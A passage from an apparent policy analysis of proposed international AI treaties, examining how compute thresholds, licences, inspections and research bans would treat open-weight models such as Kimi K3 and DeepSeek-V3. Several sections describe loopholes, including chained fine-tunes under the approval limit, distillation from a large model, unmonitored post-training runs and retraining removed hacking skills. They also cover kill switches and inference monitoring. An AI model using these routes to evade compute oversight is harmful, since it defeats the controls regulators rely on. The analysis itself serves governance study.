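| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 billion | 450 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 billion | 160 billion |

Reinforcement learning uses up the budget faster because the model has to generate the answers it is then trained on. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, on top of the six for training, so the budget covers about a quarter fewer tokens if inspectors count both steps. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, which suggests they would.

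Hobbyists' fine-tunes are far below these limits, as are some much more ambitious projects. In 2024, the American company Nous Research made Hermes 3 by fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens. One pass through that text takes about 9.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, so the company could have made ten passes without needing approval.

Large companies use far more compute for post-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model as having been trained with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The reinforcement learning alone would then be on the order of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the limit.

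Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October 2026 successor to Kimi K3, is very probably over the limit as well. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning, which Moonshot ran jointly across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot hasn't published the compute. If it pre-trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, pre-training took about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the limit would allow only about 1% of that amount for everything after pre-training. If the agreement had been in force, Moonshot could have kept K3 but probably couldn't have made K3.1 Pro.

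### How much a lawful run can change a model

The drafters set the limit at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to prevent "large modifications", but compute is only a rough guide to how much a model changes. DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example. DeepSeek made it from V3 in two main stages, both on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The first took about 198 hours and produced an experimental model called R1-Zero, and the second took about 80 hours. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so if the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, the first stage used about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the second about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

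Under the draft, the first run would just exceed the limit and the second would need approval. During the first run, the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. A slightly shorter run would have been lawful with approval and would presumably have achieved most of that gain. The estimate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues give rounded totals for V3 and R1 that differ by about ten times the limit. DeepSeek's own chip-hours are too few to account for that gap, since even at full speed the two runs together would total about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

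The drafters warn that an innovation making much better use of fine-tuning or run-time computation would be a major risk to the agreement and might come with little warning. Their ban on research into better training methods is meant to prevent such an innovation, but it can't remove methods that are already public, as R1's has been since January 2025.

The post-training limit is also harder to enforce than the main ceiling. The largest unmonitored cluster would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10<sup>23</sup>, or about five months in 16-bit arithmetic. Someone could therefore carry out a prohibited post-training run on unmonitored chips.

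The draft's memory limit makes it harder to fine-tune the biggest models. Standard training needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, including the records that guide each adjustment. The 1,280 gigabytes allowed in an unmonitored cluster are therefore enough to train a model of about 80 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 are both larger. Many fine-tuners use less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, which would let DeepSeek-V3 fit in the cluster.

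Article VII lets the coalition's technical body slow the connections between chips in monitored facilities, because training needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. This would block large illegal training runs. It could also block many small runs that Article IV allows, and the draft doesn't explain how to reconcile the two articles.

Articles II and IV set the limit for each run but have no rule for adding up successive runs. One group could fine-tune a model with just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and publish it, and another could continue from there. After a hundred such steps, the model would have had almost 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of additional training without anyone asking permission. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all training since the agreement took effect. Each fine-tuner would then need to know how much computation everyone before them had used, and few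 people who download a model from Hugging Face could find that out.

### No rule on publishing weights

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft regulates the publication of a lawfully trained model's weights. The publication ban in Article VIII covers only research. Article IV lets the technical body demand a copy of the finished model and pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, but the body cannot order a developer to keep a finished model private. Under Article XIII, states don't gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner grants it.

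The later versions haven't filled the gap. MIRI's article-by-article summary, published in May 2026, keeps the same thresholds and has no rule on releasing weights. Scher and colleagues published a version in conference proceedings in July, and its abstract describes the same two restrictions as before, on the scale of training and on dangerous research.

The omission makes some sense given the draft's purpose. If the ceiling is low enough that no lawful model can lead to superintelligence, it matters less who has a copy. The draft does show concern about weapons, though. An appendix on immediate steps recommends that, before any agreement, the United States work with China on open-weight standards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The articles don't include this recommendation.

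Inspectors might still restrict publication. Article IV lets either the American or the Chinese inspector refuse a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and doesn't list acceptable reasons, so an inspector who disliked open release could refuse runs by any developer who planned it. This may be worse for an open-source group than a written rule, because the group couldn't know in advance what would be allowed, and the draft gives developers no appeal.

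The larger consequence is that the articles would let a company publish the weights of its best closed model when it could no longer train a better one. The exemption covers all models that exist when the agreement takes effect, including those whose weights are still secret. The supply of powerful open models could therefore keep growing for years after training had stopped. Publication would also weaken a sanction that the drafters consider in their notes, barring countries outside the agreement from using AI models through an API, because those countries could download the weights instead.

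Article XV requires a country that leaves the agreement to help ensure that it can no longer "develop, train, post-train, or deploy" systems above the thresholds. The country would have to give up or disable every cluster above the sixteen-chip limit. Its citizens would still have the files of models already released, and could run the smaller models on the remaining chips.

Miotti's draft goes furthest of the others, because its ban on transfer and possession would also cover existing copies. Aguirre's safety criteria and the audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose could stop a dangerous model before its developer published it, but not afterwards.

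### The assumption of August 2025

The drafters let people keep old models because they thought running them was fairly safe. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. MIRI was more cautious when explaining the thresholds, saying that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. It noted that companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. It also expected the agreement to take effect one to two years later, so the exempt models would be roughly those of late 2026 and 2027.

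The strongest open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and K3 scored far lower but did better than any other open-weight model. K3 did not refuse to help with attacks. According to Forkast (2026), K3's developer, Moonshot, had scheduled the release of the weights for four days after the assessment. Moonshot went ahead with the release.

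On that evidence, the concession still looked defensible. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) describes a model close to the American leaders on popular benchmarks but well behind them in hacking and mathematics. A treaty signed in July would have left the public with a model less capable at hacking than those the companies had.

K3.1 Pro followed three months later, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, according to Maier. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company announced this step amid growing fear of autonomous AI hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on one hacking test from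 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

Moonshot deserves some credit for this, because a developer can reliably reduce a model's abilities only before publishing the weights. But K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone who has the weights can train it on the missing material. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could train K3.1 Pro on up to about 16 billion tokens without approval, assuming it uses as many parameters per token as K3. That is equivalent to tens of thousands of books, probably far more text than a collection of attack techniques would contain. The post-training limit therefore does little to stop someone from restoring one dangerous skill, though it does restrain companies that want to make a model better at everything.

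The drafters are more concerned about models' ability to advance AI research than about their ability to hack, but the evidence on open models' research ability is less direct. According to Maier, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete realistic programming tasks on a computer by itself. Much of AI research consists of such work. Open models also trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so anyone with enough chips can probably now get much of the help that the leading companies were getting from their own models in the summer of 2026.

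That would weaken the draft where it has few other safeguards. Article IX relies on the small number of people able to do frontier research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for states to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. If a model can do much of the same research, its owner can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, and nobody can track those copies by interviewing employees. MIRI acknowledges in its explanation of the thresholds that research restrictions would be harder to verify if this ability were widespread. The August 2025 premise was reasonable for the models of that time, but it is no longer a safe basis for exempting every model that exists on the day of signature.

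### Controls on using old models

Scher and colleagues accept that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as further training. The same applies to a model that can substantially automate AI development. They add that "controls on inference", meaning the running of a finished model, "would require more invasive measures" than their draft contains.

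Inspectors would find it harder to police the use of released models for AI research than to police training. A large training run has a recognisable pattern of chip use, but a model designing a better training method looks much like one helping with ordinary programming unless someone reads its output. Many companies already monitor their customers' requests for signs of weapons work, but no company is in a position to monitor an open model on a private machine. The drafters concede that verification could become impossible if AI abilities keep advancing before an agreement is reached.

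Some control might be possible because the strongest open models are so large. Even when compressed, Kimi K3 is too big to run on an unmonitored cluster. K3.1 Pro has the same base, so its users would mostly need a declared facility, where inspectors could in principle check what the model was doing. Such checks would miss most smaller models, and a small model can gain some of a large model's skills by training on its output. Someone could use K3.1 Pro in a declared facility to generate 200 billion tokens of text, then train an 8-billion-parameter model on them that runs on a gaming computer. The training would take just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and need no approval.

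## Licences that vary with scale and risk

A draft usually leaves some training runs alone, forbids others and requires permission for those in between. The terms of permission vary greatly. ControlAI would license the developer, the data centre and the application separately. Scholefield and colleagues would have public auditors test a model while its developer trains it. Aguirre would let most developers go ahead and make them pay for any harm. The MIRI draft would put an American and a Chinese inspector in the building before training starts.

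### Licences for training, hardware and applications

ControlAI proposes turning the national AI safety institutes into regulators that grant three kinds of licence. The first is for training any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer submits a detailed plan for reducing risks, which must match the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul and include a procedure for shutting the system down if its risks prove unacceptable. The institute decides whether to grant the licence before training begins, and continues to supervise the developer afterwards. All developers above the threshold follow the same procedure, whatever their size.

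The second licence is for data centres and cloud companies with more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s of capacity, roughly a hundred H100s. They have to track their chips and, like banks, verify who their customers are. For a small developer, this licence would mainly mean filling in a form when renting chips, and perhaps paying a higher price. The increase would probably be small. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the chip rules in a different proposal, called Plan A, would add a few percent to the price of AI chips, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year.

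The third licence is for people who build applications on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable. This is easy to administer for a closed model, because the company knows who its customers are. With an open model above the threshold, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, everyone who downloads and adapts the weights would have to apply. Nous Research would presumably have received automatic approval for Hermes 3, its lightly fine-tuned version of that model, but it would still have needed to submit an application. Someone who posts a fine-tuned model anonymously wouldn't apply, and the brief doesn't explain how a regulator would find out.

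Some prohibitions apply to models of any size, including those below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Models may not surpass humans at general tasks, break out of their designated environment or improve other AI systems. A developer who breaches these prohibitions can lose its licences, face prosecution and have its systems deleted by the regulator. *A Narrow Path*, which also requires licences for models above a certain size, goes further and lets regulators dissolve a company in extreme cases and auction its assets. Miotti defended this broad approach in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argued that compute is only a proxy for ability, because better algorithms or more computation when answering can make a model more capable without any increase in training compute.

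Two of the prohibitions are broad enough to cover ordinary open-model work. One bans any system without a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities. Read literally, it would require a safety case for even the smallest model, although ControlAI probably means only models that have such capabilities. The other bans AI that improves AI, but Ai2 used AI to write part of Olmo 3's training text, and many open projects use a small trained classifier to select better web pages. A sensible regulator wouldn't prosecute anyone over a text filter, but a volunteer group facing criminal penalties would want a written exception.

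### Audits during development

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a developer can start without a licence, but above the compute threshold it has to satisfy auditors at intervals during training. If the auditors find the risk unacceptable, the developer's government must pause the project. The national safety institutes set the threshold and carry out the main tests, with at least partial access to the model's internals. They can also demand a safety case with numerical limits on risk, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in ten thousand per year. Accredited private firms separately check the developer's information security, risk management and safety culture.

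The treaty leaves the threshold open, so an open-source group can't tell from the text whether the audits would apply to it. Earlier proposals reviewed in the same paper range from Miotti's 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to the 10<sup>25</sup> proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. Robert Trager and others suggested 10<sup>24</sup>, with licences that cloud companies would check before renting out chips. Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, chose 10<sup>23</sup> and reserved everything above it for a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject such privileges and would audit an international laboratory like any other developer.

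Weak models should get through the tests fairly quickly. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Stronger models are harder to clear because the science of testing is immature. Rewording a question can change the results considerably, and the UK's institute has stated that its tests can't certify a system as safe. If an institute takes six months to decide, a developer with savings can wait much more easily than one living on a grant.

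Auditors would also have reason to judge an open model more strictly. A company can watch how people use a hosted model and withdraw it if a later test goes badly. Auditors of an open model have to judge correctly, before release, what it could do after others have fine-tuned it. A security audit is also less useful for an open model because it protects weights that the developer intends to give away, though a theft before the safety tests are finished could still matter.

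Open models are easier to test, because any institute can download them and test them directly. Institutes may be unable to test another country's secret models in depth, so they would have to accept each other's results, and states without an institute would need to rely on a regional one.

### Liability in place of permission

Aguirre relies less on officials and more on courts. By default, whoever trains or operates a highly general, capable and autonomous system is strictly liable for the harm it causes, and an injured person can recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible. Executives and directors are personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* list safe harbours, under which a developer is liable only if it was at fault, as American law normally requires. A system qualifies if it is small, weak, narrow, demonstrably safe,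 or barely able to act without a person directing it.

The safe harbour for small models is the simplest procedure in any of the drafts. The developer only has to supply credible estimates of training compute and of the highest rate at which the model runs. The limit on training compute would be at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The other procedures require a regulator or accredited auditor to approve a safety case.

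Open developers would benefit less from this than they might expect from the numbers. Under Aguirre's method of counting compute, a tiny model taught by one the size of Grok-3 would exceed the limit. Developers who publish a model's weights also can't estimate its maximum running speed, because that depends on other people's hardware.

Aguirre also sorts systems into five tiers (RT-0 to RT-4), with requirements that apply regardless of the liability rules. A system's intelligence counts as "strong" if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

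| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case and built-in controls, including a kill switch that nobody can remove |
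| RT-4 | Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Keep the Future Human rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. Current open models rank higher because they also count as autonomous. A system is autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks alone, and anyone can connect an open model to free software that lets it do this. The strongest open models already complete many realistic programming tasks unaided and are probably in RT-3 or close to it.

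In the lower tiers, the authorities have to approve any safety case "wherever the model can be used". A company can limit the approvals it needs at first by launching in only a few countries. But people can use a published model in every country, so its developer would need approval from all of them, or from a body entitled to decide on their behalf.

### Inspectors at the training site

Scher and colleagues' procedure for the middle band, between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, works as a licence, though they don't call it one, and it is stricter than the others. The developer's government reports the run to the coalition's technical body before training starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute, and the technical body can ask for any other document. Its staff read the data at the facility or through a secure connection. Because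 training data can contain medical records, bank data or trade secrets, the draft requires safeguards against copying and a log of who looked at what. The technical body can refuse a run solely because its staff didn't get enough access.

Inspectors from the United States and China, who must be physically present at the training site, then check that the code uses only methods on the technical body's whitelist. Both must approve in writing, and either can require changes. Once training begins, the developer may make only small modifications that the technical body has approved in advance, and must report each one. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model. It can also pause training, including for a whole class of runs, so a discovery about one developer's model could stop everyone training something similar. For applications such as medical technology, the technical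 body may presume approval in advance.

The whitelist keeps powerful new methods out of medium-sized runs and helps inspectors detect forbidden research. Machine-learning researchers would find it the most restrictive condition, since trying an unlisted method is often the whole reason for training a model. The technical body can add methods to the list, but the draft has no procedure for developers to propose one.

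Approving modifications in advance doesn't suit large training runs, which can need unplanned fixes. When the training of Google's PaLM became unstable, the team restarted it from about a hundred steps earlier and skipped several hundred batches of data. If the list of approved modifications doesn't cover a fix like that, a developer renting chips by the hour has to keep paying for them while waiting for a ruling.

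American courts might object to the inspectors' discretion. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that requiring developers to get official approval before releasing an open model, or offering one through an API, is a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking or publishing. The paper accepts that a licensing regime with content-neutral safety tests could still be acceptable. The Supreme Court has objected to licensing laws that give officials unlimited discretion and, in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), to the lack of a deadline for the decision. Article IV of the MIRI draft names insufficient access to the data as one ground for refusal, but it doesn't limit the inspectors to stated grounds or set them a deadline. The free-speech claim is weaker here because the article licenses training and not publication, but it would be much stronger if an inspector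 refused a training run because the developer planned to publish the weights. Negotiators could remove most of this problem by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and setting a deadline.

### An imagined open model under two regimes

A hypothetical nonprofit wants to train an open general-purpose model with unusually good coverage of African languages. Training the planned 8 billion parameters on 10.4 trillion tokens would take 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At the efficiency Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3, 256 rented H100s would finish in about ten weeks, at a cost of about $900,000 at $2 per chip-hour. All the training text is public, and the nonprofit will publish the code and weights.

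Under ControlAI's rules, this imagined project needs no training licence because it is at one-twentieth of the threshold. Its cloud company needs a compute licence, because 256 H100s have about two and a half times the capacity that triggers that requirement, so the nonprofit has to prove its identity. Once the nonprofit has trained and published the model, people who adapt it don't need application licences, since those apply only to licensed models. The remaining danger comes from the list of prohibited abilities. If someone later builds the model into a system that improves other AI systems, the regulator can prosecute that person but can't delete everybody else's copies. The brief leaves open whether the nonprofit would also be in breach.

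Under the MIRI draft, the same project uses half the permitted maximum and needs approval. The nonprofit must first persuade its government to report the run. After that, its openness saves work because it can send the technical body a link to the data, whereas a company would have to arrange secure rooms and access logs. Inspectors can also compare the code with the whitelist before they travel. The training text would fill about 40 terabytes, far more than any team could read, but outside researchers may already have searched much of it for dangerous material.

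The nonprofit then waits for the two inspectors. If they arrive a month after the rental begins, the idle chips cost it about $370,000. It could wait for approval before signing the rental contract, but then it would need a cloud company willing to keep 256 chips free for an unknown date. After the run, the technical body can demand a copy of the model, and the nonprofit can publish the weights.

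The imagined model is too small to be subject to the post-release conditions that hurt open developers most. ControlAI's training licence requires a shutdown procedure, and Aguirre's RT-3 requires a kill switch that nobody can remove. The publisher of open weights can't guarantee either, because whoever downloads the weights also controls the software that runs them. ControlAI's licence therefore amounts to a ban on publishing any model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, unless a regulator accepts a shutdown procedure that applies only until release.

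Aguirre's Keep the Future Human describes a partial solution in hardware: chips that do a limited amount of work and then need fresh permission, so that whoever issues the permission can turn a model off by withholding it. Aguirre would require regular permission for connected clusters above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s. Regulators could then stop large-scale use of an open model without affecting people who run it on a few chips. But a company that chose open weights so that nobody could switch off its service would again depend on someone else's permission.

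### Whether licences protect incumbents

Established companies may welcome licensing because it keeps newcomers out. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, argues that licensing has this effect when the law makes safety work that a company already does a condition for releasing a model. He criticises a framework that Anthropic has proposed for the United States, not a treaty. It would cover models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to undergo outside evaluations and report regularly. Courts could fine them, pause their future releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

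Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, so Provos expects the rules to cost the company little and to delay cheaper rivals. He gives the price of the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 as $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. He accepts that the thresholds spare small laboratories, but objects that a new company can experiment freely only until it becomes a serious competitor, when it has to build the whole compliance operation at once. Anthropic also suggests replacing the compute threshold with a capability test as training gets cheaper, which would bring more developers under the rules over time.

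*A Narrow Path* has drawn a similar but much less detailed criticism. In June 2025 Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined its six policies at a hackathon organised by Apart Research, an AI safety research group. He found "a lack of equity in the licensing framework", according to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. His summary gives no reasons for the finding. It recommends oversight of chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI, neither of which would help a small developer.

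Supporters of licensing reply that only a few rich companies would have to apply. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that superintelligence is being pursued by a handful of companies investing tens of billions of dollars, and that other AI development would continue. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends thresholds more generally. It argues that few things governments regulate have a natural cut-off, but governments draw lines anyway, and these lines help keep rules proportionate.

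The threshold determines whether only rich companies would have to apply for a licence. In the table below, the lower cost assumes the efficiency used in the MIRI drafters' calculations, and the higher cost is based on Ai2's experience with Olmo 3. The last column shows how many of the twelve open models compared earlier, from Pythia-2.8B to Apertus 70B, are above each threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Chip rental for a run of that size | Open models above it |
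|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Proof of safeguards (Miotti) | $560 to $1,800 | 12 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Approval by inspectors (Scher and colleagues) | $5,600 to $18,000 | 11 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Joint international laboratory only (Bilge) | $56,000 to $180,000 | 8, with OLMo 7B on the line |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Licence (Trager and others) | $560,000 to $1.8 million | 7 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Training licence (ControlAI) or registration (Aguirre) | $5.6 million to $18 million | 0 |

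The reply holds for ControlAI, whose threshold is above even Apertus, the Swiss universities' model. The open developers above the threshold would be companies such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 exceeds it if the model was trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens. For comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Companies of that size can afford to apply, though Provos's point about growing into the rules still applies to later developers.

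The reply is wrong for the MIRI draft, under which a university group with a chip budget of $20,000 could need the approval of two governments. Much of the cost of applying is also the same for every applicant. Suppose an application takes $100,000 of staff time. At Ai2's efficiency, that is less than 1% of the chip bill for the smallest run that needs ControlAI's licence, about 11% of the imagined nonprofit's bill, and more than five times the bill for a run just above the MIRI threshold.

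Provos's argument applies only partly to a treaty. He complains that Anthropic's framework would bind law-abiding American companies but not foreign open models, whereas a treaty with worldwide membership would cover both. Under the MIRI draft, a large company also could not use its safety staff to get permission for a bigger model, because nobody may exceed the ceiling without a special exemption. The company's advantage would come from the models it already has. ControlAI's scheme is closer to what Provos fears, since a company that satisfies the regulator can keep training larger models until one reaches a prohibited ability.

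Regulating developers instead of models would spare small groups more reliably. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests rules that apply only above a certain level of yearly spending on AI research or computing. The imagined nonprofit would almost certainly be exempt, and so would Ai2 if the threshold were near Anthropic's $1 billion. But financial measures can mislead too. Matt Perault of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Lawfare that AI start-ups often need large investments from the outset, so a small company can look like a big one. The MIRI drafters couldn't rely on spending anyway, because they expect better algorithms to let developers with modest budgets train dangerous models.

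Regulators could also make licence applications cheaper. A Lawfare podcast covers a proposal for "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once software could do the compliance work at low cost. This approach suits open projects because software can check their public code and data without anyone having to negotiate access. Under the MIRI draft, an automatic check against the whitelist could replace part of the inspectors' work on runs just above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Someone would still have to confirm that the chips were running the published code, and the drafters doubt that anyone can yet do that remotely.

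## Exemptions for academic research and single-purpose AI

Under a plain compute threshold, a chatbot and a model that reads DNA face the same rules if training them took the same amount of computation. The MIRI draft distinguishes between them through two exemptions. Article IV, paragraph 4 lets the coalition's technical body exempt certain training runs from the compute limits. Article VIII restricts research that would advance general AI capabilities, but not research on specific applications. Both exemptions depend on the kind of work, and neither gives universities or nonprofits special treatment.

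### Excusing a training run

Paragraph 4 lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the technical body's Director-General deems safe. The technical body may allow runs for such work above the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ceiling under its own oversight, or presume approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Some single-purpose models are big enough to need an exemption. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, predicts and generates DNA sequences but can't hold a conversation or write software. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each counted as a token. By the usual formula, its training took 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than twice the ceiling. The weights, code and training data are public, so Evo 2 is open source in the strict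 sense.

To train a successor of the same size, the institute would need the Director-General to judge the work safe. The Director-General might not, because a model that writes genomes raises worries about biological weapons even if it brings superintelligence no closer. For this reason, Evo 2's makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data.

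The exemption is also discretionary. The technical body "may" grant it, and either the United States or China can veto the decision without giving a reason, so each could block the other's medical models. Going ahead without an exemption is very risky because, under Article II, any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would apply even to a group of hospitals that trained too large a model, whatever the model did.

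The presumption of approval is also limited because it applies only to the technical body. A run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector as well, and paragraph 4 doesn't mention the inspectors.

Makers of simple tools might gain more from a narrower definition of AI, because they need no permission for software that falls outside it. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, and want negotiators to make clear that it excludes obviously safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition.

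### Free, controlled and banned research

Article VIII permits application-specific research outright, so researchers don't have to apply for permission. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The work must not advance general cognitive capabilities. The permission covers only the research, so a drug-discovery group that wants to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is still subject to Article IV.

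Research Controls, a division of the technical body, sorts everything that Article VIII restricts into two categories, controlled and banned. Controlled research can continue, but the researchers' government must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Governments must not carry out banned research and must prevent anyone within their borders from doing so. The draft has no criteria for deciding which category a project belongs in. Researchers can ask the division for a ruling or a change to the categories, and the division can also change the categories on its own initiative.

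The condition about general capabilities is hard to apply in advance. The transformer, which the drafters cite as an example of a sudden jump in efficiency, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. The paper reported better translation from English into German, which is clearly a specific application, so a regulator would probably have allowed the research. Within a few years, nearly every leading language model used the design.

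Single-purpose applications can also be hard to separate from general AI. Article VIII lists scientific discovery among the exempt applications, but much of that work now relies on general language models. A team that makes such a model better at chemistry may well make it better at reasoning about other things.

### The missing university licence

Researchers' need for access comes up often in arguments about open models, but the MIRI draft contains no licence that universities or nonprofit researchers could get by meeting set conditions. ControlAI applies one procedure to every developer above its threshold, and Aguirre's tiers depend on a system's capabilities and how much computation it uses.

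The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled their challenge inspections, offers a precedent for exempting research. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it, or up to 10 kilograms with its government's approval. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, an essay on earlier research bans, recommends borrowing the convention's system of sorting chemicals into three classes by how much use they have outside weapons.

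For training runs, the exemption below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP already works a little like the 100-gram rule. An equivalent for research would be harder to write, because a better training method discovered on a tiny model may work just as well in a large data centre. Negotiators could still let accredited laboratories do controlled research by default, and require a reasoned decision from Research Controls before anyone stopped them.

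American export law comes closer to an academic exemption. The drafters suggest that the United States could enforce Article VIII partly through its "deemed export" rules, which require a licence before anyone shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the country. Those rules exempt fundamental research intended for publication. Under Article VIII, however, publication is one of the ways to break the ban.

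### Studying the weights of an open model

Suppose a university group doing interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, wants to learn how DeepSeek-V3 distinguishes true statements from false ones. The group may keep the weights because the draft exempts models already released. Running the model and recording its internal signals doesn't count as training.

The draft's rules on training might cover the group's tools. A common method uses sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that learn to break a model's signals into recognisable features, such as mentions of a city or signs of an error in code. Training one adjusts parameters, so it meets the draft's definition of a training run. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, contains more than 400 of them. Google DeepMind says the project used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, which comes to about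 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The project would have needed approval if counted as a single run, but each autoencoder took about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP on average, well within the exemption if counted separately. The draft doesn't specify which way to count, as with LinMix's thousands of small models.

Article VIII probably doesn't restrict the group's research, since the research aims to explain an existing model, not to build a stronger one. But explanations can help people who build models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. Later that year, a team designing an alternative to the transformer used a test based on that finding to see what its design lacked. An official who knew this history could reasonably classify some interpretability work as controlled.

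Neither article mentions interpretability or alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The omission is strange because the draft depends on that research to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might lift once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant problems. The exemption for "safety evaluations" in Article IV may cover part of this work, but it concerns training runs and depends on a decision that either power can veto. Adding a sentence to Article VIII that names interpretability alongside drug discovery would give these researchers much stronger protection.

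The interviews and job tracking under Article IX extend to people who work in areas adjacent to restricted research, and the United States and China may also place auditors in high-risk organisations. An interpretability researcher who used to work at a leading AI company could face these checks even while doing lawful work. Researchers would also depend on the owners of models whose weights are not public for access, perhaps through an interface.

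### Publishing a more efficient training method

A second university group finds a way to train language models with half the usual computation. Its experiments use small models and need no approval, but the group runs into difficulty when it writes the paper.

The wording of Article VIII favours the group. It restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed to develop superintelligent systems, and halving them is not obviously dramatic. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8.4 months on average, so the discovery would equal less than a year of ordinary progress. The drafters' notes are much stricter, extending the ban to any work that could make training more efficient. A treaty's text normally outweighs the commentary, but officials who write detailed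 rules would read both. Miotti's 2023 treaty has no qualifier like "dramatically" in its definition of algorithmic improvement, which includes advances that reduce the computation, data or time required.

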